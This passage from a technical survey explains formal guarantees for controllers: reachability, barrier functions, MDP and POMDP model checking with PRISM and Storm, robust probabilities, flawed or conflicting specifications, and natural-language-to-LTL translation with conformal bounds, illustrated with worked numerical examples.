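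The guarantee holds only if each short plan ends in a state from which the rest of the task is still possible. For the car, each plan must end with d at least v²/(2a). Tumova and colleagues cite a 2012 method by Wongpiromsarn and others that plans over a receding horizon for temporal logic specifications. It orders groups of states by how close they are to the goal. For each group, solving a small synthesis problem shows that the controller can reach a closer group while maintaining a condition that rules out dead ends. Together, these small proofs guarantee the whole task. A suitable ordering and condition can be hard to find, and a controller for the full problem may still exist even if none are found.

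### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Other methods work directly with the equations of motion. One of them, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, describes the winning region with a function V of the state. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative in a collision. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur starting from x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The winning region is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0.

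If the machine moves according to ẋ = f(x, u, w), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u the control input and w the disturbance, then V satisfies

min { l(x) − V(x), maxᵤ min_w ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w) } = 0

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, so the second expression is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. The equation requires both expressions to be at least zero and one of them to equal zero. The first requirement keeps V from exceeding the present margin, since the smallest margin over the future can't be larger than the margin now. Where V is below the present margin, the best the controller can do against the worst disturbance is to hold V constant. The maximum and minimum correspond to the robot's replies and the cart's moves in the finite game.

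For the car, l is the distance d, and the solution is V = d − v²/(2a), which is how far from the obstacle the car would stop if it braked fully now. If the braking could be anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s², the worst case would be 3 m/s², which gives V = d − v²/6.

Few machines have such a simple solution. Computers usually approximate V at the points of a grid, so the computation again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though there is no finite game to build. Tumova and colleagues also note that the robustness guarantees of this approach require solving, at least approximately, a high-dimensional partial differential equation.

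### Barrier functions

A barrier function h avoids computing the whole winning region. The designer proposes a safe set, the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and proves that the controller can always keep the machine inside it. For a machine with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, Tumova and colleagues give this condition. For every x in the safe set, some allowed input u must satisfy

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

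The left side is the rate of change of h. On the right, α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. When h = 0, the condition prevents h from decreasing, so the state can't cross the boundary. Further inside, h may decrease, but only at a limited rate. With α(h) = γh, h is at least h(0)e^(−γt) at time t, so it never becomes negative if h(0) isn't negative.

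The function h = d − v²/(2a) works for the car. If u is the braking the controller applies, then d changes at rate −v and v at rate −u, so the condition becomes

−v + (v/a)u ≥ −γh

At 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the car must brake fully when the distance is 10 m and by at least 2.5 m/s² when it is 15 m. At 20 m or more, it doesn't need to brake. On the wet road, this h is no longer a barrier function. At 10 m and 10 m/s, h falls by 4 m per second even under the maximum braking of 3 m/s², so the car leaves the safe set.

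A controller can use the condition to filter a preferred input, perhaps from a human driver, by applying the closest allowed input that satisfies the inequality. Because the inequality is linear in u, a computer can find this input in real time by solving a small optimisation problem. A second inequality can require progress towards a goal, but the two may conflict, for example if the goal is behind the obstacle.

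The hard part is finding h. The distance d alone is not a barrier function for the car, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. A moving car that has reached d = 0 can't avoid a collision however hard it brakes. Tumova and colleagues call finding valid barrier functions under input limits a difficult and open problem. Some researchers train neural networks to represent these functions, an approach discussed in the section on verifying networks.

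### Control envelopes

A barrier filter allows many inputs when the machine is well inside the safe set. A control envelope explicitly describes such safe choices, so engineers can choose among them by other criteria. For instance, a train controller could choose the most fuel-efficient action that keeps the train within the speed limit.

In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) compute control envelopes from hybrid games, which are games between a controller and its environment that combine discrete choices with motion governed by differential equations. Their method gives each point in the game a formula describing states from which the controller can win the rest of the game. At each decision, the controller may take any action that leads to a state satisfying the next formula. A single formula can cover infinitely many states, so the method doesn't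 need to divide the state space into a grid.

In their introductory example, a point has position x and velocity v, and the controller must keep x above zero. Each round, it has two options. It can add a fixed amount a to v as many times as it likes, or it can lower v by 1 and choose a new value for a. The environment then lets the point move for as long as it likes. The algorithm finds that the controller can win from every state that satisfies

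x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0)

If v is negative when the environment takes over, the environment can wait until x falls below zero. The controller must therefore first make v non-negative, which it can do by repeated addition if a is positive. The second option lowers v before the point moves, so it is safe only if v is at least 1.

The algorithm works backwards through the description of the game. For each loop, it must guess an invariant, a condition that stays true however often the loop repeats, and then prove that the guess is right. A poor guess can exclude safe actions, but the proof rules out unsafe ones. Kabra and colleagues prove that a most permissive solution always exists, although checking whether it includes a particular action may be hard. Their practical algorithm therefore looks for envelopes that a controller can check efficiently.

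For the braking car with one decision per second, the envelope allows braking whenever d is at least v²/(2a). It allows holding speed for the next second only if d is at least v + v²/(2a), which is 20 m when v is 10 m/s and a is 5 m/s². The extra 10 m is the distance the car covers before its next decision.

### The driverless car that stuttered

The self-driving car that got stuck stuttering in an intersection was Alice, the same vehicle whose emergency commands could get lost. Mitra and colleagues describe how, in the qualifying event of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, Alice completed two tasks and then failed the third, which involved sharp left turns into traffic. The slow steering let the car drift, which made the safety system brake. Each time this happened, the planner produced a new path with an even sharper turn, until Alice was about to collide and the organisers disqualified it.

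The team had tested each component separately, using informal assumptions about the others. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test driving had not revealed the fault. *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, 2009) analysed how the planner, controller and vehicle worked together. In its model, the car moves continuously and the controller recalculates steering and acceleration at regular intervals. New paths and brake commands can arrive at any time in between.

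The goal was to prove that Alice, an autonomous car, would never stray more than a fixed distance from its path. The proof uses a set of states, defined by limits on the car's deviation, heading error and speed, which the car should never leave. As with a barrier function, the proof is about what happens at the boundary of the set, but it must also allow for the time between control decisions. For each part of the boundary, either the controller's last decision steers the car back inwards when it reaches the boundary, or the controller made that decision so far from the boundary that the car can't get there before the next one. The proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

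The analysis produced conditions on the paths that Alice could follow safely. The car gradually corrects its deviation and heading error as it drives along a straight segment, so a longer segment can lead into a sharper turn. The safety system must also avoid braking below a certain speed, because the steering limit tightens as the car slows down.

Under these conditions, allowing larger deviations permits sharper turns, but then the safety system may brake only at higher speeds. The team had never quantified this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speeds. The 2023 monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues therefore faults the parameters, not the software design.

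Mitra and colleagues recommend that the designer of each component write down everything that its surroundings, including the other components, might do. For Alice's controller, that includes sending a new path or a brake command at any moment. The 2009 proof also assumes that each new path starts at the car's current position and that, when the path arrives, the car is not facing too far away from it or going too fast. The model calculates how fast the car turns from its speed and steering angle alone, as if the tyres never slipped. On a wet road, Alice could therefore leave a path that was proved safe.

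## What can be guaranteed when the environment is random or only partly known?

In the straight corridor, no controller could keep the robot safe from a cart that might make any move. If the designer knows how likely each move is, the model becomes an MDP, and a weaker guarantee may still be possible. The specification then requires the controller to satisfy a formula φ with probability at least λ, written P≥λ(φ) in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026).

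Suppose the robot is at its charger in cell 1 and the cart is in cell 4. Each turn, someone permanently locks the cart in place with probability 0.5; otherwise, the cart moves one cell towards the robot. If the robot stays at its charger, the cart needs three moves to reach it, so they collide with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The robot therefore satisfies G ¬collision ∧ G F charger with probability 0.875, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not 0.9. No controller does better, because the cart can reach the robot in three moves wherever the robot goes.

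Without the lock, the probability of staying safe forever would be zero. The cart would keep wandering, with a fixed chance of every possible move at each turn, and would sooner or later make three moves in a row towards the robot.

### Computing the best probability

As in the earlier games, the algorithm combines the model with an automaton for the formula, and this automaton must be deterministic. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes the usual construction, which uses a Rabin automaton. Whether a Rabin automaton accepts a run depends on which states the run visits infinitely often and which it visits only finitely often.

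The algorithm then looks for end components in the product. An end component is a set of states in which the controller can keep the system forever, moving from any state in the set to any other. The controller can make the system visit all these states infinitely often with probability 1. If that satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition, the controller has succeeded once the system enters the component. In the corridor, the robot reaches such a component when someone locks the cart in cell 2, 3 or 4, because it can then safely stay at the charger.

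Whatever the controller does, the run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. The best probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the best probability of reaching an accepting component. If V(s) is this probability from state s, then V(s) = 1 in the accepting components, V(s) = 0 where the controller can't reach one, and elsewhere

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If the cart is k moves away from the robot at the charger, the equation becomes Vₖ = 0.5 + 0.5 Vₖ₋₁ with V₀ = 0, which gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for k = 1, 2 and 3. In general the equations can have several solutions, because a state that can loop back to itself may satisfy V = V for any value. The correct solution is the smallest.

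Linear programming finds this solution by minimising the sum of the values, subject to V(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every action. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also describe a second linear program, whose variables are the expected number of times the controller takes each action in each state. The policy then chooses actions in proportion to these numbers. This version makes it easy to combine requirements, such as limits on the probability of entering a danger zone and on the expected fuel cost.

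Value iteration instead starts with zero everywhere except the target and applies the equation repeatedly. This example adapts one from *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues. A robot can try to get through a busy door, which works one time in ten, or drive to a junction. Beyond the door, it reaches its goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up at the junction. From the junction, it can return to the start or take a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or a dead end. If the robot always tries the door and never takes the shortcut, it eventually reaches its goal with probability 1.

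| Round | Start | Beyond the door | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third round, no value changes by more than 0.04, so a program that stops when changes fall below 0.05 would report 0.54 for the start instead of 1. Real tools use much smaller limits, but Hartmanns and colleagues warn that this stopping rule, which implementations used for years, can give arbitrarily wrong results. The error is especially dangerous when the target is a collision, because value iteration then underestimates the risk.

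*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes one remedy, an algorithm that also computes the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps and uses it to limit how far the answer can be from the truth. In theory, linear programming takes polynomial time, whereas value iteration can take exponential time. But Hartmanns and colleagues found a simple family of MDPs on which every linear-programming solver they tested that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave wrong results. They recommend a version of value iteration with a sound stopping rule as the default. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids rounding errors but is usually slower.

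### PRISM and Storm

The programs PRISM and Storm carry out these computations. The user describes a model in a compact language and asks, for example, for the highest probability of reaching a goal. The program builds the MDP, solves it and can return the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game. The players must pick sixteen pieces of fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. A die roll determines whether they pick a particular kind of fruit, pick a fruit of their choice or move the raven.

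The MDP for this game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. A good rule is to choose the fruit with the most pieces left. When Volk and colleagues relaxed the required precision from 0.000001 to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815. If the required probability of winning were 0.6, anyone relying on this result would wrongly conclude that no policy is good enough.

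Such tools can handle models much larger than this game. The limit depends mainly on memory and on how regular the model is. If a program stores each transition as an 8-byte probability and a 4-byte state number, a billion transitions take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary workstation. Regular models can also be compressed. Storm can represent the game's transitions with 946 nodes in a decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated structure only once, and merging states that behave identically removes 95 per cent of the game's states.

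### When the probabilities are uncertain

Suppose a robot must make two crossings, and the success probability of each is estimated from data to be 0.9. The estimated probability of completing both is 0.9² = 0.81, which meets a threshold of 0.8. But if the data show only that each probability lies between 0.85 and 0.93, the designer can guarantee only 0.85² = 0.7225, which is below the threshold.

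A model with such ranges is a robust MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which the controller chooses an action and an adversary, usually called nature, then chooses the probabilities from the allowed set. The equation for the best probability gains a minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ p(s′) V(s′)

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that nature may choose from after action a in state s. If the set is defined by an interval for each next state's probability, the minimum is easy to compute. The algorithm first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the state that is worst for the controller and raising each as far as its upper limit allows. At a crossing, this gives failure its upper limit of 0.15. The value is therefore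 0.85 before the second crossing and 0.85 × 0.85 before the first.

The robot may still meet the 0.8 threshold, even though the designer can't yet guarantee it. With the most favourable probabilities, it would complete both crossings with probability 0.93² = 0.8649. To guarantee 0.8, the designer would have to show that each crossing succeeds with probability at least √0.8, or about 0.894. With an estimate of 0.9, the margin of error must therefore be less than 0.006. More data may narrow the intervals enough (a later section explains how to estimate them from samples).

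Small uncertainties matter more in longer tasks. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues replaced each die probability of 1/6 with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. With the worst die allowed, the best achievable probability of winning fell from 0.6314 to 0.4315, and with the most favourable die it rose to 0.7961. A game lasts more than 20 rounds on average, so the effect of a slightly unfavourable die accumulates.

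The equation assumes that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently, a property called rectangularity. Suppose instead that whatever makes one crossing harder makes the other easier, so that the two success probabilities always add up to 1.8. Neither can then fall below 0.87, since the other can't exceed 0.93. The worst case becomes 0.87 × 0.93 = 0.8091, which meets the threshold. Ignoring this link still gives a valid guarantee, but a pessimistic one. According to Suilen and colleagues, allowing such links generally makes even evaluating a fixed policy NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

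The interval for the second crossing must also hold for robots that have just completed the first, because an MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The interval might not hold for them if engineers measured each crossing separately. Suppose each crossing succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but every robot that fails the second has completed the first. The probability of completing both is then 0.70, below the supposedly guaranteed 0.7225. Engineers may be able to restore the assumption by adding to the state whatever affects both crossings, such as the weather or the condition of the battery.

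### When the controller can't see the state

All the controllers so far know which state the system is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives only an observation, which several states may share. It can still use the history of its actions and observations to calculate a belief, meaning a probability for each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ is

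b′(s′) ∝ Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s) for every state s′ that produces o

and zero for all other states. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot stands at the first of two doors. The first leads to a staircase and the second, further east, leads to the charger. Each command to drive east takes the robot to the second door with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A wall stops it from going past the second door. The doors look the same to its sensors, so a controller that always gives the same command for the same observation either never enters a door or goes down the stairs.

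A controller that counts its commands can do better. After n commands to drive east, the robot is still at the first door with probability 0.4ⁿ. If it then enters, it finds the charger with probability 0.84 for n = 2 and 0.936 for n = 3. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot on a grid moves east twice before turning south. A controller can also use randomness instead of memory. If the robot drives east with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise enters the door, it finds the charger with probability 0.983, but it needs 100 commands on average.

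Treating each belief as a state turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general when there is no time limit. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability. This limit is more severe than the doubly exponential time needed for LTL synthesis, because more computing power makes somewhat larger LTL problems solvable but cannot overcome undecidability.

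Model checkers can still calculate bounds by exploring some of the beliefs. Volk and colleagues changed the orchard game so that someone secretly removes fruit before it starts. A player who can see the trees wins with probability 0.6657, while one who can't wins with probability 0.6599. Storm's upper and lower bounds agreed to four decimal places here, but in other models a wide gap may remain.

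Another approach is to search only for finite-memory controllers up to a chosen size. Once such a controller is fixed, the closed loop is a Markov chain (an MDP with no choices left), so a model checker can compute its probability of success. The guarantee is as strong as it would be for any other policy in the same model. Some researchers represent these controllers as recurrent neural networks, which a later section covers.

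When the task is to reach a goal, restricting controllers to finite memory mainly sacrifices the ability to prove that the task is impossible. If any policy succeeds with probability above the threshold, its probability of having reached the goal exceeds the threshold after some finite number of steps, and a finite memory can store everything observed up to then. Trying larger and larger memories will therefore eventually find a suitable controller if one exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and stopping it at some size does not rule out a controller with a larger memory.

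Limiting a controller's memory can lower the probability of success much more when the task never ends. Suppose the robot returns to the first door after every charge and must keep charging forever without taking the stairs. Any finite-memory controller has a minimum risk of error per round, so its probability of never making a mistake is zero. A controller with unlimited memory could send three commands in the first round, four in the second, and so on. The risk per round then shrinks fast enough that the robot avoids the stairs forever with probability just under 0.9.

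This loss matters less for a robot with a limited working life. Sending ten commands in every round gives a 0.90 probability of completing 1,000 rounds. But this figure assumes that each command works with probability 0.6. If the true probability is 0.5, the same controller has only a 0.38 probability of completing 1,000 rounds. Robust POMDPs account for uncertainty in these probabilities, but they are at least as hard to solve as ordinary POMDPs.

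### All runs or a stated probability?

A guarantee for all runs is appropriate when nobody can justify the probabilities. For example, people may change how they push the cart, or an attacker may deliberately choose the least likely move. Such a guarantee is also appropriate for failures that the controller can always avoid, such as Alice's missed pause command, because there is no reason to accept even a small probability of them.

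A probabilistic guarantee is the better choice when some failures are unavoidable and their frequency is stable enough to measure, as with sensor noise or worn parts. In the orchard game, the die might show the raven every time, so no policy wins in every run. Requiring a win in every run would therefore not distinguish good strategies from bad ones.

Even a probability of 1 is weaker than a guarantee for all runs. The robot at the busy door eventually gets through with probability 1, although there is a run in which every attempt fails. For a liveness property, this difference is usually acceptable as long as the failures are random. If someone is holding the door shut, the robot may never get through.

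Many systems contain both kinds of uncertainty. On the ring, for example, people choose where the cart goes, but chance determines whether the robot's wheels slip. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe stochastic games for such cases, which PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can solve. The controller maximises the probability of success it can guarantee whatever strategy the other player uses.

Suppose that each time the robot tries to move, it has a 1% chance of slipping and staying where it is. If it slips when the cart approaches, the cart can hit it on the next turn. Against a cart that moves every turn, the probability that the robot makes 100 moves without slipping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability that it never slips is zero, so no controller can meet any positive threshold for G ¬collision. The designer has to limit the requirement to a period, such as the next 20 turns, over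 which the robot can meet it with probability of about 0.82.

If a controller is proved safe in all runs, a single collision shows that the model or its implementation is wrong. If it is only guaranteed to be safe with probability 0.99, one collision is compatible with the guarantee, and engineers need records of many runs to find out whether the true probability is lower.

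## Where do specifications come from, and what if they are wrong?

A machine with a valid proof and an accurate model can still do the wrong thing if its specification allows it. A human programmer may notice that an instruction makes no sense, but a synthesis algorithm has only the formula and treats any controller that satisfies it as correct.

Engineers can write formulas by hand. Tumova and colleagues also describe tools that produce them from structured English, a graphical interface or ordinary language, and methods that learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour.

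Even experts write incorrect specifications. In one of Tumova and colleagues' examples, a robot's formula ends in ¬G epoxy, which is meant to keep it off an epoxy floor. But ¬G epoxy only requires the robot to be off that floor at least once. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy. A controller synthesised from the printed formula could cross the floor on every round, and the proof that it satisfies the formula would still be valid.

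The same formula sends the robot to the kitchen and the charger again and again. If either of them is off the epoxy floor, the last part of the formula rules out nothing more. Researchers call such a part vacuous. Maoz and Shalom (2020) found that vacuous parts are common in published benchmarks and built a tool to find them, described in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

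A GR(1) specification requires the system to keep reaching its goals if certain things keep happening in the environment. The formula is also true if those things stop happening, so a controller may be able to satisfy it by making them stop.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. The designer assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, and so can't block the middle column forever.

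The GR(1) solver slugs found a controller that blocks the other robot, whereas a sensible controller would wait for it to pass and then go through. Once the other robot has gone up through the middle, the controlled robot drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the middle column instead. Either way, the other robot can no longer visit both its cells, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, even though the controlled robot never visits the upper left cell.

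In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) analysed 79 specifications and found that they commonly allow the system to force the environment to break the assumptions made about it. Their tool shows how the system could do this and finds a minimal set of assumptions that makes it possible, so the designer knows which ones to rewrite.

Other repairs change the solver. One uses a stricter reading of the implication, under which the system must meet its safety requirements for as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) tests this reading on a device that must grant every request at the next step. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests but never to repeat one before it gets a grant. If the device never grants anything, the environment can't satisfy both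 assumptions, so the ordinary implication holds. The stricter reading rules this out, because the first missing grant violates a safety requirement while the environment has done nothing wrong. But if the device only has to grant each request eventually, the stricter reading doesn't stop it from withholding grants, since no finite delay violates a liveness requirement.

Majumdar and colleagues handle this case by also requiring that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to satisfy its liveness assumptions. No LTL formula can express this, because an LTL formula is evaluated on each run separately and the requirement depends on which other runs remain possible. Their algorithm therefore uses four nested fixed-point computations instead of three, but its worst-case time is still quadratic in the number of states. In the maze, it finds the controller that waits its turn.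 If the other robot visits its cells whenever nothing prevents it, both robots keep reaching their goals. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also synthesises controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption.

An assumption can also fail when the controller did nothing to cause it. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the implication from assumptions to requirements is true whatever happens next, so the controller could stop serving planes altogether. Some methods tolerate a limited number of violations, provided the system has enough time to recover between them. Others allow small violations of the requirements in response to small violations of the assumptions. Bloem and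 colleagues reviewed many such proposals and concluded that each fell short in some respect. For instance, methods that plan for the worst case may do less than they could when conditions are better.

When the assumptions are too weak for any controller to exist, software can propose stronger ones. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which an algorithm computes a counterstrategy, generates assumptions, each of which would rule it out, and repeats this until the specification is realisable. The procedure selects assumptions that make a controller possible, whether or not they are true, so someone still has to judge whether they are realistic.

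### When the rules conflict

Rules that people wrote for each other can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks, where one rule suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly beside such a line, a driver may be unable to pass without breaking one of the two rules.

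Suppose the lane is 4 m wide, both cars are 1.8 m wide and the parked car is against the kerb. Passing with the full 1 m gap takes 4.6 m, so the moving car must either cross the line by 0.6 m or leave a gap of only 0.4 m. It could obey both rules by waiting behind the parked car forever. If the specification also requires the moving car to reach its destination, and the parked car may never leave, no controller can satisfy the specification.

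Minimum-violation planning still produces a plan when specifications conflict. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), the designer supplies LTL formulas in order of priority. Planners commonly use such a ranking lexicographically, comparing two plans on the most important formula and moving to the next only if they tie.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this to a car that can't pass a broken-down vehicle without leaving its lane. The planner rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. For example, in decimal digits, if keeping a safe gap from the vehicle ranks above staying in the lane and each digit counts tenths of a metre, crossing the line by 0.6 m scores 06 and leaving a gap 0.6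 m too small scores 60. The planner chooses the lower score, so the car crosses the line. No violation of the lower rule can outweigh even a one-level violation of the higher rule, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough one could.

The remaining guarantee is comparative. The planner in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) looks for the least unsafe trajectory among those that reach the goal, and uses a cost function to break ties. If some trajectory reaches the goal without breaking a rule, the best trajectory breaks none. Otherwise, the guarantee puts no limit on how serious the violation may be. Waiting behind the parked car isn't an option, because it doesn't reach the goal. If every route to the destination involved a collision, the planner's criterion would still select one. A designer who wants the car to stop instead must rank reaching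 the goal below avoiding collisions.

The ranking is therefore part of the specification and can be wrong too. One handbook only "suggests" the gap and the other "prohibits" crossing the line, so a literal reader would give the line priority. That ranking would be less safe, because a car that passes with 0.4 m to spare could hit an opening door, while briefly crossing into an empty lane endangers nobody.

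### Learning formulas from runs

When nobody has written a specification, an algorithm can try to infer one from recorded runs. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1MINE, a tool that takes a set of good runs and a set of bad ones and looks for a GR(1) formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one.

GR1MINE fixes the form of the formula and searches only for the conditions that go into it. The user specifies which signals belong to the environment and which to the system. Only the environment's signals may appear in the recurring assumptions, and only the system's in the goals. The search starts with conditions that contain a single signal and moves on to longer ones if none fit. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints, tests each combination and reuses information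 from earlier failures.

Kouteili and colleagues compared GR1MINE with an earlier tool, ATLAS, on 120 existing specifications. Half were in GR(1) form, and the other half came from the SYNTCOMP collection and were not in that form. For each specification, they generated 20 good and 20 bad runs of six steps, the last part of which repeats forever, and gave each tool three minutes.

| Tool | GR(1) set: formula found | SYNTCOMP set: formula found | Realisable |
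|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 98 of 98 |
| ATLAS, any LTL formula | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 39 of 51 |
| ATLAS, GR(1) form only | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 23 of 23 |

The unrealisable formulas came from ignoring the difference between the environment and the system. In one case, ATLAS returned a formula requiring only that a certain request eventually arrive. The environment sends the requests, so no controller can ensure this. GR1MINE could use the request signal only in an assumption.

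The experiment tested whether a controller exists for each learned formula, not whether the formula was equivalent to the original. Forty runs are usually far too few to establish equivalence. With just two signals, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six labels, so at least 4,056 don't appear among the examples, and formulas that agree on the examples can disagree on any of the others.

Suppose that in the good run, a request arrives at the first step and a grant follows two steps later. In the bad run, the same request is never granted. Both F grant and G (request ⇒ F grant) separate the two runs. However, a third run in which the system grants the first request but never grants a later one satisfies F grant and violates G (request ⇒ F grant). A learner that favours short formulas will choose F grant, and a controller synthesised from it may ignore every request after the first. More examples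 would rule out F grant, but other formulas would still fit.

A GR(1) formula is an implication from assumptions to goals, which adds to the ambiguity. A good run only has to satisfy the implication, so the learner can explain it by choosing an assumption that the run breaks. The run then provides no evidence about the goals. Real logs also lack the repeating part that the runs in this experiment have, so someone has to decide whether a missing grant was late or was never going to come.

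### Translating ordinary language

Language models make it easy to turn an instruction into a formula, but a syntactically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a statistical guarantee to the translation. It builds an LTL formula one piece at a time, sampling a language model several times for each operator or atomic proposition and using the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence.

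For the instruction to pick up the red box and place it in storage, the model might propose "red box" twice, "red package" once, "green bottle" once and something invalid once. The method discards the invalid answer and counts "red package" as "red box", because they mean nearly the same thing. "Red box" then has a frequency of 0.75 and "green bottle" 0.25. The method keeps every answer whose frequency is above a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction (explained in a later section) from instructions with known translations. If one answer remains, it becomes part of the formula. If several remain, a second language model answers the same question, and the method keeps only the answers that both models support. If more than one is still left, a user chooses.

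In experiments, the method translated up to 99 per cent of new instructions correctly, with a user intervention rate of 0.378 per cent. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5 to 4 per cent.

The guarantee is that the final formula has the same meaning as the instruction with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets α. This probability is an average over instructions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so rare and complicated instructions could fail much more often. It also depends on help from a user who recognises the right answer when asked. The guarantee doesn't cover an instruction that fails to express what the person wanted.

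The known translations also have to be right. Sundarsingh and colleagues translate the red box instruction as F (picked up red box ∧ F (in storage ∧ put down)), where "put down" is true when the robot places whatever it is carrying. This formula would be true even if the robot picked up the red box, left it in the corridor and then put a bottle in storage. If calibration examples contain such errors, the guarantee is of agreement with the mistaken translations.

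*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the system decline to translate an instruction. It works with any translator and scores each formula in two ways. First, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. Second, it runs the translator several times and checks how often the formulas are equivalent. It accepts the formula only if the combined score is good enough.

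Neither signal is very reliable alone. When GPT-5.2 translated into signal temporal logic, each signal ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 87 per cent for a fine-tuned Llama model translating into SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations.

The guarantee limits the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong. To set the threshold, the method counts the wrong translations it would have accepted among n calibration examples and requires

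(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, the method can allow four errors. With α = 0.005, even zero errors would give 0.01, which is above α, so the method has to reject every translation until it has more examples.

Setting α = 0.05 limits accepted errors to 5 per cent of all instructions, including rejected ones, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. Suppose that the translator is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the score is useless. The method can then accept about 17 per cent of translations at random, and 30 per cent of those will be wrong, which is 5 per cent of all instructions. With a perfect score, it could accept 75 per cent, and only one in 15 of these would be wrong. The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate for a particular threshold may exceed it. Like the guarantee for ConformalNL2LTL,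 it requires new instructions to resemble the calibration examples, so Wang and colleagues screen out unusual instructions before translating them.

### Finding mistakes by writing the formula

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues argue that formal methods are often more useful for questioning a design than for proving it correct. On this view, even an imperfect formula can be worth writing, because it reveals problems such as conflicting requirements while the design is easy to change. The two Singapore rules are in separate handbooks, and a person could learn both without noticing that they conflict. If an engineer specifies both rules and the requirement to reach the destination, and includes badly parked cars in the model, a complete solver will report that no controller exists.

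Other automatic checks find other kinds of mistakes. Maoz and Ringert's tool would flag the assumptions in the maze, and a vacuity check could flag ¬G epoxy. But these checks only compare parts of the specification with each other and with the model. They would not flag the corridor formula that let the robot and the cart swap places, because "never share a cell" is a consistent and meaningful requirement. To find that mistake, someone has to think of the swap or see it in a simulation.

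## Can a guarantee be learned from interaction alone?

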